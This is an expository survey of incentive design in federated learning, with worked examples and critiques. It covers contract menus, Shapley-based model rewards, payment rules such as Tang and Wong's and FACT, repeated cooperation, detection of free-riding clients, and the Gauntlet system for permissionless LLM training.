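A low-cost client has an incentive to overstate its costs, because the server would then help it sooner and give it more accuracy per record. If one of the ten original clients claimed a cost of 0.00002 instead of 0.00001, it would contribute 7,847 records instead of 12,107. Its model would be almost as accurate, and its utility would rise from 0.811 to 0.853.

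For clients with two cost levels, Karimireddy and colleagues propose a single schedule with two slopes. Beyond the amount of data that a high-cost client would collect alone, each extra record raises the accuracy a client receives, first by the high cost per record and then by the low cost. High-cost clients stop contributing where the slope changes, and low-cost clients continue until they earn the full model.

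High-cost clients receive a weaker model. If the server gave them the full model for their smaller contribution, low-cost clients would contribute only that much too.

Suppose five of the ten clients have a cost of 0.00001 and the other five have a cost of 0.00002. The server knows this split but not which cost each client has.

| What the server offers | Records per low-cost client | Records per high-cost client | Total | Accuracy for low-cost clients | Accuracy for high-cost clients |
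| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs visible | 11,908 | 7,764 | 98,360 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| Costs hidden, two slopes | 11,635 | 3,619 | 76,270 | 0.927 | 0.847 |
| Costs hidden, same contract for all | 7,627 | 7,627 | 76,270 | 0.927 | 0.927 |

The last row shows a simpler alternative, in which the server collects the same total by asking every client for 7,627 records and gives every client the full model. High-cost clients are no better off than they would be alone, but low-cost clients earn an information rent of 0.040.

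The two designs tie here because the share of low-cost clients, one half, equals the ratio of the low cost to the high cost. With more low-cost clients, the server collects more by separating the two types. With fewer, it does better with one contract. (Karimireddy and colleagues' formula recommends full separation once the share reaches one third in this example. That is too low. With four low-cost clients out of ten, the two-slope schedule collects about 67,700 records and the single contract still collects 76,270.)

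### Promising a model that does not exist yet

*Paid with Models* (Wang et al.) extends the problem to any number of cost levels. The server offers a menu of contracts that reward clients with models, and it chooses the menu to maximize the full model's average accuracy.

Such a promise is difficult to write when the server does not know each client's costs. Suppose a menu asks low-cost clients for 12,000 records and high-cost clients for 4,000. Ten clients could bring anything from 40,000 to 120,000 records, depending on how many have low costs, so the best model the server can deliver has an accuracy between 0.918 and 0.932. The server does not know where in that range the accuracy will fall until the clients have chosen their contracts, so it might be unable to honour a contract that promised 0.93 to everyone.

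The rewards are therefore random when clients sign, and a full contract would have to specify a model for every possible mix of clients. Wang and colleagues avoid this by working with averages. A client decides whether to join by looking at the average value of the model it will receive, so the server needs to choose only that average and an amount of data for each type. Once the mix is known, it gives every client of type i a model worth

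(tᵢ / t̄ᵢ) × the value of the full model

where tᵢ is the average value promised to that type and t̄ᵢ is the average value of the full model. Both averages take into account that at least one client of type i has joined, which the client knows because it is one itself. If the ratio is 90% and value is proportional to accuracy, the client in the example receives an accuracy between 0.827 and 0.839. The server can always deliver this, because no client is ever due more than the full model.

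If costs are visible, the best plan is to give everyone the full model and collect as much data from each client as it will supply without leaving, as under accuracy shaping. If costs are hidden, only the clients with the lowest cost are guaranteed the full model, and those with the highest cost get the same utility as they would alone.

The server never gains by excluding a type of client. It can always offer a high-cost client the model that client would have trained alone, in return for the data the client would have collected alone. The server loses nothing by making this offer, no other type of client prefers it to their own, and the pool gains records. A server that pays money does not have this option, so it sometimes earns more by turning high-cost clients away.

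Wang and colleagues solved the problem numerically for a model worth 100 at perfect accuracy. They considered two types of client, with costs of 0.02 and 0.01 per unit of data. Working alone, these clients would use 716 and 1,149 units and get models worth 69.6 and 75.6. Under the contracts, both types contributed more and got better models. The server was more likely to offer everyone the same contract when high-cost clients were common. Hidden costs reduced the quality of the full model most when there were few clients and the two types were about equally common.

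With ten clients and five client types, the contracts also worked when no type would have trained alone. In another case, every type would have trained alone, but the lowest-cost type contributed less than it would have alone, because a larger requirement would have made it choose the next contract down.

In a third case the highest cost was 500 times the lowest. A client with the highest cost contributed 104.3 units of data at 0.5 each, spending 52.2, and received a model worth 52.2. It got a model it could not have built alone but no net benefit, which follows from Wang and colleagues' own result that the highest-cost type only breaks even. They nevertheless present the case as evidence that small players can still gain from collaboration.

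They also argue that without a contract, hidden costs rule out any equilibrium in which clients contribute. In their proof, they choose each type's contribution as though all clients of that type decided together, then show that a single client would deviate. Such equilibria can exist if each client chooses for itself from the start. For example, with two clients, each equally likely to have a cost of 0.00001 or 0.00002, plain sharing has an equilibrium in which a client contributes about 2,800 records if its cost is low and 1,200 if it is high. Both amounts are still far too low, but the clients do contribute some data.

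### Making a weaker model

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server could train on part of the data or add random noise to the finished model. Sim and colleagues developed a detailed method for participants who give their data to a trusted central party.

One scheme decides what model each party deserves by valuing the data it contributes. It measures a dataset's value by how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, so the parties don't have to agree on a test set. Each party's share is its Shapley value, which is the value its data add when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

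In their example, party 1's data are worth 7 alone, party 2's are worth 5, and the combined data are worth 8. Party 1 adds 7 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 5. Party 2 adds 5 or 1, so its value is 3. If the reward were money, party 1 would get 5 and party 2 would get 3. But the central party can copy a model, so it can give party 1 the full model, worth 8, and raise party 2's reward proportionally from 3 to 4.8. Party 2 would then leave, because it can build a model worth 5 on its own.

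Sim and colleagues therefore add an adjustable exponent, ρ, to the rule:

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ × v

Here φᵢ is the party's Shapley value, φ* is the largest Shapley value and v is the value of the full model. With ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. In the example, party 2 is willing to stay if ρ is at most 0.92. It receives a model worth 6.2 when ρ = 0.5 and the full model when ρ = 0. A lower ρ brings the weaker parties' models closer to the best one, which gives those parties less reason to improve their data.

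The central party adds random noise to the other parties' outcomes, such as disease progression in their patients, before training, and adjusts the amount until the model has the value it wants. It leaves the recipient's own data unchanged, so the recipient can't repair the model by retraining it on that data. The recipient gets the full model if there is no noise, and only what it could have built alone if the noise is unlimited.

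Sim and colleagues tested this on simulated data, records of 442 diabetes patients and California house prices. In one simulation, one party's data covered the whole range of an important variable, and the other two parties' data each covered half. With ρ = 1, those two parties' rewards were worth 85% and 89% of the full model.

A model's measured value did not always match its performance. On the diabetes and housing data, a party's reward model predicted worse than its own model about 15% of the time. In a test with ten parties and ρ = 0.5, most parties' predictions were nearly as good as the full model's, because the task did not require all the data. On such tasks, a server cannot deter free-riding by threatening to give out noisier models.

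Karimireddy and colleagues criticise such schemes for assuming that the parties are already willing to contribute the data they have. Rewards that rise with contributions do encourage effort, but the Shapley formula, unlike accuracy shaping, does not compare the extra accuracy from another record with the cost of that record.

Later work changes how the central party values contributions. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) uses relative instead of absolute contributions. It satisfies the same incentive conditions but distributes the rewards differently. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) lets parties add noise to protect their privacy. A party that adds less noise gives up more privacy but has a higher Shapley value, so it can earn a better model. This works only if the central party accounts for the noise when it trains. If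 it treats noisy data as exact, the party that gives up more privacy gets a lower reward.

### Weaker models during training

Clients receive the shared model throughout federated averaging, so by the last round a free-rider already has a copy nearly as good as the final one. A server that wants to give a client a weaker model must therefore start doing so before training ends.

In *Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Kong, Li and Zhou (2022) have the server rank the clients' models on its own test records and average each client's model only with lower-ranked ones. A free-rider ranked last gets no help from the other clients' models. But this requires a good test set, which the server may not have.

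Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, let each client keep its own version of the model. In every round, the server sends a client the average of its own update and a random selection of the others'. The share of other clients' updates in that selection is

(p / p_ceil)^(1−κ)

where p is the client's contribution, p_ceil is a ceiling set by the server and κ, between 0 and 1, controls how generously the server shares. In a federation of 50, a client at a quarter of the ceiling gets updates from 13 of the other 49 when κ = 0 and from 25 when κ = 0.5. A client at or above the ceiling gets all 49, so it gains nothing by contributing more than that. Measuring contributions against the largest contributor instead of a fixed ceiling would be a mistake, because the clients could then settle on contributing equally little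 and all receive everything.

Weak models do harm here that does not arise in Karimireddy and colleagues' equilibrium. A client that receives a poor model trains from it and produces poor updates, which the server passes on to clients that contributed a great deal. Wu and colleagues show that if even one client contributes less than the maximum, they cannot guarantee that any client's model will reach the best possible accuracy. Their remedy is to occasionally send each client a high-quality reference model, in randomly chosen rounds. All the models then approach the best one if training continues long enough, although a client that leaves early may still have a worse model.

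Wu and colleagues ran an experiment with 50 clients and 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. Without reference models, a client that contributed very little reached 4.6% accuracy with κ = 0 and 19.2% with κ = 0.8. At κ = 0.5, the correlation between the accuracy clients received and the accuracy they could reach alone was 0.88. Sending each client the reference model with 1% probability each round raised accuracy but lowered the correlation to 0.61.

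Even that small probability creates a loophole. Over 1,000 rounds, a free-rider can expect to receive the reference model about ten times, typically for the last time about 100 rounds before the end. Wu and colleagues observed that the free-rider's model got worse again after each delivery, as poor updates accumulated. A free-rider could avoid this by saving the good copy and ignoring later updates.

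Wu and colleagues also compared their method with four others in 29 combinations of dataset and data distribution, measuring the share of clients that got a model at least as accurate as one trained alone. Their method had the highest share, or tied for it, in 24 of the 29, and in 17 of those the share was 100%. Its share was much lower, at 46%, on CIFAR-10 when each client had photographs from only three of the ten categories, so more than half the clients would have got a more accurate model by training alone. The next-best method did far worse in that case, with a share of 2%.

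Another test measured contribution by how often a client took part in training. The correlation between contribution and accuracy was 0.94, and the clients' average accuracy was 44%, compared with 24% under Kong, Li and Zhou's ranking. Each client's contribution was fixed in these experiments, so the results show that the server can deliver better models to clients that contribute more, but not that clients would contribute more in response.

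### Waste, copies and resale

All these methods can waste value, because they weaken a client's model when the server could hand over the full version at no extra cost. Accuracy shaping avoids this waste when the server can see clients' costs and clients respond as the theory predicts, because nobody then receives a weak model. When costs are hidden, it does waste value. In the two-slope example, each high-cost client gets an accuracy of 0.847, although the server could give it 0.927 at no extra cost.

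Once the data are in, the server will be tempted to do that. But if low-cost clients expect it to relent, they will also contribute only 3,619 records, and the total will fall from 76,270 to about 36,200. So the server has to commit to handing out a worse model than it could. Where a single contract collects as much data, as it does in that example, the server has no reason to withhold the better model.

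Accuracy shaping, like a menu of contracts, fails if clients can fake their contributions. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also need a way to verify the data when they stay with the clients.

Clients may also copy or resell the model. In the original ten-client example, a client that contributed nothing could buy the full model from another member at any price below 0.12 and come out ahead. Making the copy costs the seller nothing, so competition between sellers would push the price towards zero. If clients expect to buy the full model this cheaply, the threat of receiving a weaker one won't deter free-riding, and their incentives will be the same as under plain sharing.

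Rival companies would be reluctant to sell one another a good model, but hospitals that treat different populations are more likely to pass on copies because they lose little by sharing. A federation can forbid resale in its contracts, but it can enforce the ban only if it can detect private copies.

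## Payments and long-term cooperation among the members

Hospitals that jointly own a model may refuse to give one another weaker copies of it. Because the server owns nothing, it then has no reward to offer. A member that wants its partners to do more work can pay them or make its own future effort depend on how they behave.

### A price for each round of training

Tang and Wong designed a payment rule for this setting. Each organisation sends the server two numbers: how many rounds of training it wants and a price per round. The server averages the requested rounds, and every organisation must then compute fast enough to complete that many before a deadline. To set the payments, the server arranges the organisations in a circle. For every round, organisation n receives

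πₙ₊₁ − πₙ₊₂

which is the price named by the next organisation minus the price named by the one after that. If the difference is negative, organisation n pays. Each price enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the transfers add up to zero and the members need no outside money. No organisation's own price affects what it pays.

Suppose three hospitals each spend €5 per round. Round r is worth 17 − 0.1r euros to hospital A, 11 − 0.1r to B and 8 − 0.1r to C.

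| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds it would want without payments | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Price it names | €4 | €0 | €5 |
| Transfer per round | Pays €5 | Receives €1 | Receives €4 |
| Gain from 70 rounds before transfers | €595 | €175 | −€35 |
| Gain from 70 rounds after transfers | €245 | €245 | €245 |

At these prices, all three hospitals want exactly 70 rounds. For A, another round would be worth €10, which just covers its €5 of computing and its €5 payment. The other two also break even on another round once they count the payments they receive. Across the three hospitals the payments cancel, so the round's total value equals its total cost. This is Samuelson's condition for efficiency, so any number of rounds that all members agree on at the going prices is efficient.

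Tang and Wong simulated ten organisations with 600 MNIST images each and 60 seconds for training. When all ten valued accuracy equally, the payments shrank to zero. When five valued it at $4 per unit and five at $16, those with the higher valuation paid the others, and total welfare matched the optimum. In *A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Tang, Peng and Wong (2024) found that the rule produced more rounds and higher welfare than no incentive at all, especially when valuations differed widely. They also ran the negotiation on a blockchain, where ten organisations took 1.11 hours to agree, which is acceptable for training that lasts one to ten days.

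### Where the rule can fail

Some equilibria of Tang and Wong's rule are inefficient because the rule limits the number of rounds that a member can request. Tang and Wong incorrectly state that every equilibrium is efficient.

Suppose each hospital can request at most 150 rounds, and all three name a price of zero. A requests 150 rounds, B requests 30 and C requests none, so the average is 60. B wants exactly 60. A wants more and C wants fewer, but their requests are already at the maximum and minimum. No hospital gains by naming a different price, because the price it names affects only the others. These choices are therefore an equilibrium, but they result in 60 rounds instead of 70.

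Other prices can do more harm. If C names €10 and the others name zero, A must pay B €10 per round. If B then requests 150 rounds and the others request none, the average is 50 rounds and A loses €25. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that members gain by joining, either. The proof would work if members could request any number of rounds, including a negative one, but the average might then be a number they couldn't run.

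In the simulations, an iterative procedure selects the efficient equilibrium. At each step, organisations announce how many rounds they want at current prices. Prices then shift so that organisations asking for more rounds than their neighbours pay more, and those asking for fewer receive more. Organisations can keep their costs and valuations private, but they must follow the procedure honestly.

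Hospital A can gain more by cheating. If it acts throughout as though each round were worth €3 less to it, the procedure settles on 60 rounds and A pays €3 for each. Its gain rises from €245 to €360, while the other two hospitals lose a total of €130. This is the false signal that Samuelson warned about, and A can send it without stating a valuation. The outcome is efficient if all members already know one another's payoffs and play the right equilibrium, but a member that is unsure what the others will do can't count on that.

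Members must also do the work that the server assigns. Tang and colleagues prove that, at the efficient prices, no member gains by changing its processing speed. A member's speed affects it only by changing the number of rounds, and at these prices it already has the number it wants. But the proof considers only changes in speed, so it doesn't rule out a member returning the model without training it, which would meet every deadline and save the cost of computing.

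The participation constraint is also too easy to satisfy, because Tang and Wong compare joining with having no training and no model. If the model were a true public good, an outsider would still get it. In the example, A and C would choose 75 rounds without B. If they could train an equally good model, B would gain €544 by staying out and using it, compared with €245 as a member. A federation that can exclude outsiders avoids this problem, although its members could still train alone.

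### Limits on any payment rule

In 1977, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that the only efficient payment rules that make honesty each member's best choice, whatever the others report, belong to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves family. They also showed that the payments under these rules do not, in general, add up to zero, so no rule can always guarantee efficiency, honesty and balanced payments together.

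For example, three hospitals are considering a joint labelling project. If each paid a third of the cost, the first would gain €20, the second would gain €10 and the third would lose €18. The project is worthwhile overall, but only the first hospital's report changes the decision, so it pays €8, the net loss to the other two. If the server shared this money between those two, the third would get €4. The third could then claim a loss of €25, which would raise the payments without stopping the project and increase its share to €10. The hospitals therefore have to give the money to an outsider to keep the reports honest.

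Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, in "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" (1983), required only that telling the truth be best on average if the other side is also truthful. They considered one buyer and one seller, such as a hospital that wants another to label its scans. If each side's valuation is private and the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no voluntary rule with a balanced budget ensures that they trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. When value and cost are each equally likely to be anything from €0 to €100, the best rule produces a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least €25, and it captures 84% of the possible gains.

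George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the problem can become much worse in large groups. Suppose each of 1,000 members values a shared project at either €100 or €20, with equal probability, and the project costs €50 per member. The project is almost certainly worthwhile, because the average value is €60. But one member's answer rarely decides whether it goes ahead, so members who value it at €100 claim to value it at €20. The group can't charge anyone much more than €20, and the project fails. The problem is less severe in a federation of five hospitals, because each answer is more likely to affect the decision.

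Tang and Wong's rule is consistent with these theorems because its equilibrium assumes that members know one another's payoffs. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that payment rules can be efficient, balance the budget and make honest reporting each member's best choice on average if members cannot withdraw after learning their own valuations. A consortium should therefore agree on binding payment rules before its members know what a particular project will cost them.

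### A penalty and a competition

Bornstein and colleagues designed FACT for clients that may lie about their costs. The scheme is meant to get each client to contribute as much data as it would use if it trained a model alone.

The server asks each client for its cost per record, calculates how many records the client would use if it trained alone, and charges a penalty for using fewer. Suppose ten clients with equal costs would each use 5,000 records alone. If they pool 50,000 records, a client that drops one saves the cost of that record and loses accuracy worth only 1% of that cost. The penalty rises by the other 99%, so the client gains nothing by dropping the record. But a client can still overstate its cost to reduce the number of records it must use to avoid the penalty.

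FACT therefore charges each client a fee that, together with the penalty, equals the full value the client gets from the other clients' data. Each client then faces the same choice as if it were training alone. The server then puts the clients into random groups of three, and the client with the middle reported cost in each group wins about three times the average fee. The other two end up exactly as well off as if they had trained alone.

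A client does best to report its true cost if it believes that cost is the median and does not collude. A client that knows its cost is lower than 80% of the others has a 32% chance of winning if it reports that cost, but 50% if it reports the median. Two colluding clients could report extreme costs so that a partner in their group would win. The damage from such lies is limited because the fee adjusts to offset any change in the penalty. In the paper's algebra, the reported cost affects only the chance of winning, and every client still contributes its solo amount. However, the server must know how many records each client actually used.

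In experiments with 16 clients, FACT reduced a client's average loss to as little as a third of its level when training alone on CIFAR-10, and a quarter on MNIST. This loss includes data costs and payments as well as the model's error. For ten clients training a model to diagnose skin cancer, the reduction was nearly 66%. Bornstein and colleagues also found that clients did best by reporting their true costs. However, they drew rivals' costs from a distribution centred on each client's own cost, which guaranteed this result. It also made the average winnings 50% too high, because each client won half the time, when only one client in three can win a real competition.

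The solo amount also doesn't maximise total welfare. When costs are equal, it produces too much data. The table shows the ten clients' losses before any payments, in units of the cost of 5,000 records.

| | Total records | Error per client | Average data cost per client | Average total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each client alone | 50,000, not shared | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain sharing | 5,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
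| FACT | 50,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Efficient total | 15,811 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

By this measure, FACT does no better than the free-riding it eliminates. It produces a much better model, but the extra data costs the clients as much as the added accuracy is worth to them. The solo amounts can fall short of the efficient total when costs are very unequal. If nine of the ten clients had costs 100 times as high, those nine would use 500 records each, and the total would be 9,500, below the efficient total of 15,811.

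### Sharing the profits

Companies that sell services based on a shared model can reward one another out of the proceeds. *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* compares four ways to divide the profit: equally, in proportion to each member's correctly labelled records, by Shapley values, or by a leave-one-out rule that measures how much accuracy would fall without each member's data.

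The comparison used five clients with 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs each. The clients' only loss from contributing data was privacy, and profit rose with the square of the model's accuracy. Splitting the profit equally gave clients with accurate labels no more reason to contribute than clients with many wrong labels. Under the other rules, clients with better labels contributed more data, and leave-one-out generally produced the most accurate model. But when all the clients had equally good data, three of the five contributed nothing under leave-one-out.

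Leave-one-out payments can concentrate the work among the largest contributors, because a client that falls behind earns so little that it may as well stop contributing. Suppose two clients contribute 8,000 and 2,000 records, and the model's error is inversely proportional to the total. Removing the larger dataset raises the error 16 times as much as removing the smaller one, so the larger contributor gets 94% of the profit, compared with 80% if profit were split in proportion to records.

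These rules avoid Holmström's problem of dividing a team's output because they use information about each member's contribution. They also give members a reason to inflate that contribution, for instance by copying records. The paper suggests that leave-one-out and Shapley values would discourage copying, since duplicates add little accuracy, but does not test this.

### Cooperation without payments

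Organisations that expect to work together again can reward effort without money. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) studies clients that train a new model every week or month as fresh data arrive.

In the equilibrium of a single project, the clients that value accuracy most relative to their computing costs use all their data, at most one client uses part of its data, and the rest free-ride. For repeated projects, Zhang and colleagues propose that some of the free-riders contribute, in amounts that leave every client better off than in that equilibrium. If any client then contributes less than agreed, they all return to the single-project equilibrium permanently.

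The threat works if clients care enough about the future. Let δ be the value of a gain in the next project relative to the same gain now. Cheating does not pay if

δ ≥ (u_cheat − u_cooperate) / (u_cheat − u_punish)

In the earlier example of ten clients with a cost of 0.00001 per record, each client gets a utility of 0.8854 if they all contribute an equal share of the efficient total. A client that contributes nothing while the others cooperate gets 0.9046. In each later project it gets 0.8572, assuming somebody else then collects the data. Cooperation therefore requires a δ of at least 0.0192/0.0474, or 0.41. We can also read δ as the probability that there will be another project, so a 41% chance would be enough.

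Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 and 10,000 records per client. In a federation of 200 clients, the number of free-riders fell from 137 to one. In a federation of 181 clients, the data used for training rose by 82%, from 610,000 records to about 1.1 million, but this was only 61% of the data available. With 100 clients, the former free-riders used all their data once δ reached 0.87.

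These results assume that clients report truthfully how much they value accuracy relative to their computing costs, and that the server can verify how much data each one uses. A client that understated its interest in the model might be asked for less data. A false accusation would end cooperation permanently, and if the server wrongly accused each of ten honest members in 1% of projects, this would happen about once every ten projects. A shorter punishment would limit the damage, but it would deter only more patient clients.

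Cooperation can also break down when the clients know which project will be the last. Nobody can punish a client for cheating in that project, so all the clients play the single-project equilibrium. Cheating in the project before it then brings no later punishment either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier project. This approach is therefore poorly suited to federations with a fixed term. The threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe when the members would all gain by forgiving one another and starting again.

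### One member acting alone

Chen and colleagues propose that a single organisation can control the federation's total welfare without negotiating with the others. It would use a zero-determinant strategy, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. The organisation chooses at random how many rounds of each project to join, with probabilities that depend on what every member did in the previous project. It sets these probabilities so that total welfare averages a fixed level, whatever the others do.

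Chen and colleagues simulated ten organisations over 20 projects of 33 rounds each. One organisation used the strategy, while the others always trained, never trained, chose at random or followed other simple rules. They report that total welfare settled at the same value every time.

One organisation seems unlikely to have that much influence. If the other nine never train, it can reduce the model's error by at most 0.054 under Chen and colleagues' formula, by joining all 33 rounds. If the other nine always train, the error falls by at least 0.251 whatever the first organisation does. For members with equal costs and valuations, total welfare could be the same in both cases only if training costs were at least 88% of the model's value under full participation. The derivation assumes that a suitable strategy exists, but the paper does not check this for its ten organisations.

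Where such a strategy exists, the average welfare it can guarantee may be low. The organisation can hold average welfare at a given level only if it has an action that achieves at least that much when the others are least helpful. In a federation of free-riders, this limits it to the level it could reach if nobody else trained. The strategy also gives the others no reason to contribute more, because their extra effort doesn't change the long-run total.

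## Checking what clients send

Contract menus, accuracy shaping and FACT's penalty all require the server to know how much each client contributed, but it receives only a list of weights. If the server has suitable records of its own, it can test the weights on them, as it does when it pays for accuracy. Otherwise it has to examine the updates to tell real training from imitation, then exclude the imitators or refuse to pay them.

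### Why fake updates are hard to notice

Lin, Du and Liu (2019) named the problem in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. They considered a client that has no data, or wants to save computation, and makes up an update from what the server sends it. They treated detection as a search for anomalies, in which the server compares the updates in a round and flags any that look different from the rest.

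A popular detection method trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct clients' updates, and treats the updates that are hardest to reconstruct as suspicious. Lin and colleagues tested it with 100 clients, one of them a free-rider. The network reconstructed one fake update better than any honest one, probably because the fake update's numbers varied so little. Lin and colleagues then designed a detector that takes this variation into account, and it caught most of their free-riders. They assumed that a free-rider never trains in any round. This is reasonable for a client without data, but a client that wants to cut its costs might still train in some rounds.

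The server cannot rely on the shared model to reveal free-riding either. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, studied a client that returns the model it received. The average then contains some of the old model, which slows training but does not change the final model. Suppose the honest clients alone would halve the distance between a weight and its final value in every round. If free-riders claim a share f of all the records, each round leaves (1 + f)/2 of the distance instead of half. Closing 99% of the distance takes about 7 rounds without free-riders, 16 if they claim half the records and 90 if they claim nine-tenths.

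Fraboni and colleagues prove that, on average, training with free-riders converges to the model the honest clients would have produced by themselves. The federation loses the free-riders' data, and nobody can tell from the model what those data would have added. In the paper's experiments, five honest clients trained alongside one, five or 45 free-riders. On a Shakespeare text-prediction task, the final accuracy was similar in all three cases, although training was extremely slow with 45.

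A server can easily spot an exact copy of the shared model. Disguised copies are harder to find, and defences against sabotage do not help much, because they flag abnormal updates and disguised copies stay close to the shared model.

### Catching clients that stop training

A hospital may train honestly for weeks and then stop when its budget is cut. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) presents a detector for clients that stop training partway through.

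One check has each client count, during training, how often each weight in one layer of the network changed by more than the average amount. A client that adjusts the weights 240 times therefore reports a count between 0 and 240 for each weight in that layer. A client that skips training has to invent these counts as well as the update.

An earlier detector added up the counts over all rounds, so a client's honest start masked its later free-riding. Nakamura's server judges each round separately:

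1. It calculates the counts that a client would report if it merely imitated recent changes in the shared model. It can do this because it has kept the models it sent out.
2. It scores each client on how closely its counts resemble this imitation, and on how far they differ from other clients' counts.
3. It looks for a group of clients that stands apart on these scores. If at least half of the group also exceeds a set limit on one of them, the server leaves the whole group out of that round's average.

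Nakamura tested this with ten clients that all trained honestly for two rounds before one stopped. The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Adult, a set of census records for predicting income. Each dataset had two versions, one with similar data across clients and one with different data. Nakamura tried five ways of faking an update on each version, for a total of 40 settings. The detector was scored by F1, which equals 1 only if it flags every free-rider and nobody else. Its average F1 was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.86 in the other. The earlier detector scored zero in four settings, even when it judged rounds separately.

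The lowest score came from the Adult dataset when the data differed across clients. In one of five runs, an honest client's counts happened to resemble the simulated imitation.

False alarms were much more common when no client was free-riding. With ten honest clients, the detector wrongly flagged them 8.8% of the time on Adult and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. Over the 80 rounds of CIFAR-10 training, that is about 78 wrongful exclusions. When one client was free-riding, the results imply only about three, probably because the free-rider made the honest clients look alike. If one federation in ten had a free-rider, about nine flags in ten would fall on honest clients.

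A server can reduce this problem by waiting for repeated flags. It would flag a persistent free-rider in nearly every round, but an honest client in only about 8 of 80 rounds if the false alarms were spread evenly.

Both error rates affect what a contract has to pay. Suppose a client receives r unless the server flags it, and honest training costs it c. The server flags a free-rider with probability d and an honest client with probability q. Honest training is the better choice if

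(1 − q)r − c ≥ (1 − d)r

which means that r must be at least c/(d − q). This is Saig and colleagues' formula for the smallest budget, with d − q as the distance between the two distributions of results. A detector that catches every free-rider and wrongly flags 9.7% of honest clients needs a payment 11% above cost. With d = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the payment has to be 3.3 times the cost.

Nakamura's server, however, sends every client the same model, including clients it has flagged. A flagged free-rider therefore loses nothing, so the detector protects the average but gives clients no reason to train.

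The detector also requires most clients to be honest, because it compares each client with the majority. Nakamura argues that free-riders would not want to be in the majority, since the model would then be unlikely to improve. But the model in Fraboni and colleagues' experiment reached similar accuracy when 45 of the 50 clients were free-riders, and in Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem every client except the one with the lowest costs free-rides. Comparing clients may therefore be least reliable when most of them free-ride.

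Partial effort is harder to catch than no effort because a client that trains on a tenth of its records still produces genuine counts. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tests a related case where one of five clients duplicates a very small dataset until it looks as large as the average. Scores based only on the updates generally identified this client, but they were less reliable early in training and sometimes flagged an honest client instead.

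### Paying for better updates

A server can also score every update and pay more for the better ones. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that does this on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. In a live run, anyone could help train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model without approval or identification.

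A computer called a validator tests an update by applying a small part of it to the current model:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the model's error on a random sample of training text, θ the current weights, Δ the participant's update and β a small step size. A useful update lowers the error, so its score is positive. Scores fluctuate from round to round, so the validator ranks five participants against one another in each round and adjusts a long-term rating for each, similar to a chess rating.

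A participant could earn a good rating by copying another participant's update. To prevent this, the validator assigns each participant its own portion of text and checks whether the update reduces the model's error more on that portion than on other text. Participants that trained on their portion usually pass, while copiers pass about half the time. The validator counts a pass as +1 and a failure as −1, and multiplies the rating by a running average of these results, which is close to zero for a copier. It also cuts this average by a quarter whenever an update is late, malformed or based on an outdated model, so five such cuts in a row leave 24% of it.

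To set the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest participant's score from everyone's, squares the results and divides the tokens in proportion. Participants with final scores of 1, 2 and 4 would get nothing, 10% and 90%. Squaring discourages people from registering one set of computers under many names. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, ten computers working as one participant would count ten times as much as the same ten registered separately.

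The run lasted 20,000 rounds, and each round used the 15 highest-scoring participants. The standard script processed about 400,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per round, but participants had time to process more. In the first half of the run, the model improved faster than a conventionally trained one using 15 machines and the standard amount of text. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants processed extra text or tuned their settings, although they could not observe which. The final model scored within half a percentage point of the conventional one on three benchmarks. The effect of the payments is uncertain because there was no unpaid run for comparison. A simulation did confirm that processing twice as much text earns a higher rating, whereas a pass-or-fail detector does not reward extra work.

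*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run with Gauntlet. At least 70 participants, each expected to have eight or more high-end Nvidia processors, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round, and Gauntlet accepted updates from 16.9 of them. The system accepted at most 20 per round and kept spare participants to replace any that dropped out, so the gap does not measure cheating.

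The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* says people would have enjoyed the new model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. The run is better evidence that strangers can train a model together for pay than that they can compete with the leading laboratories.

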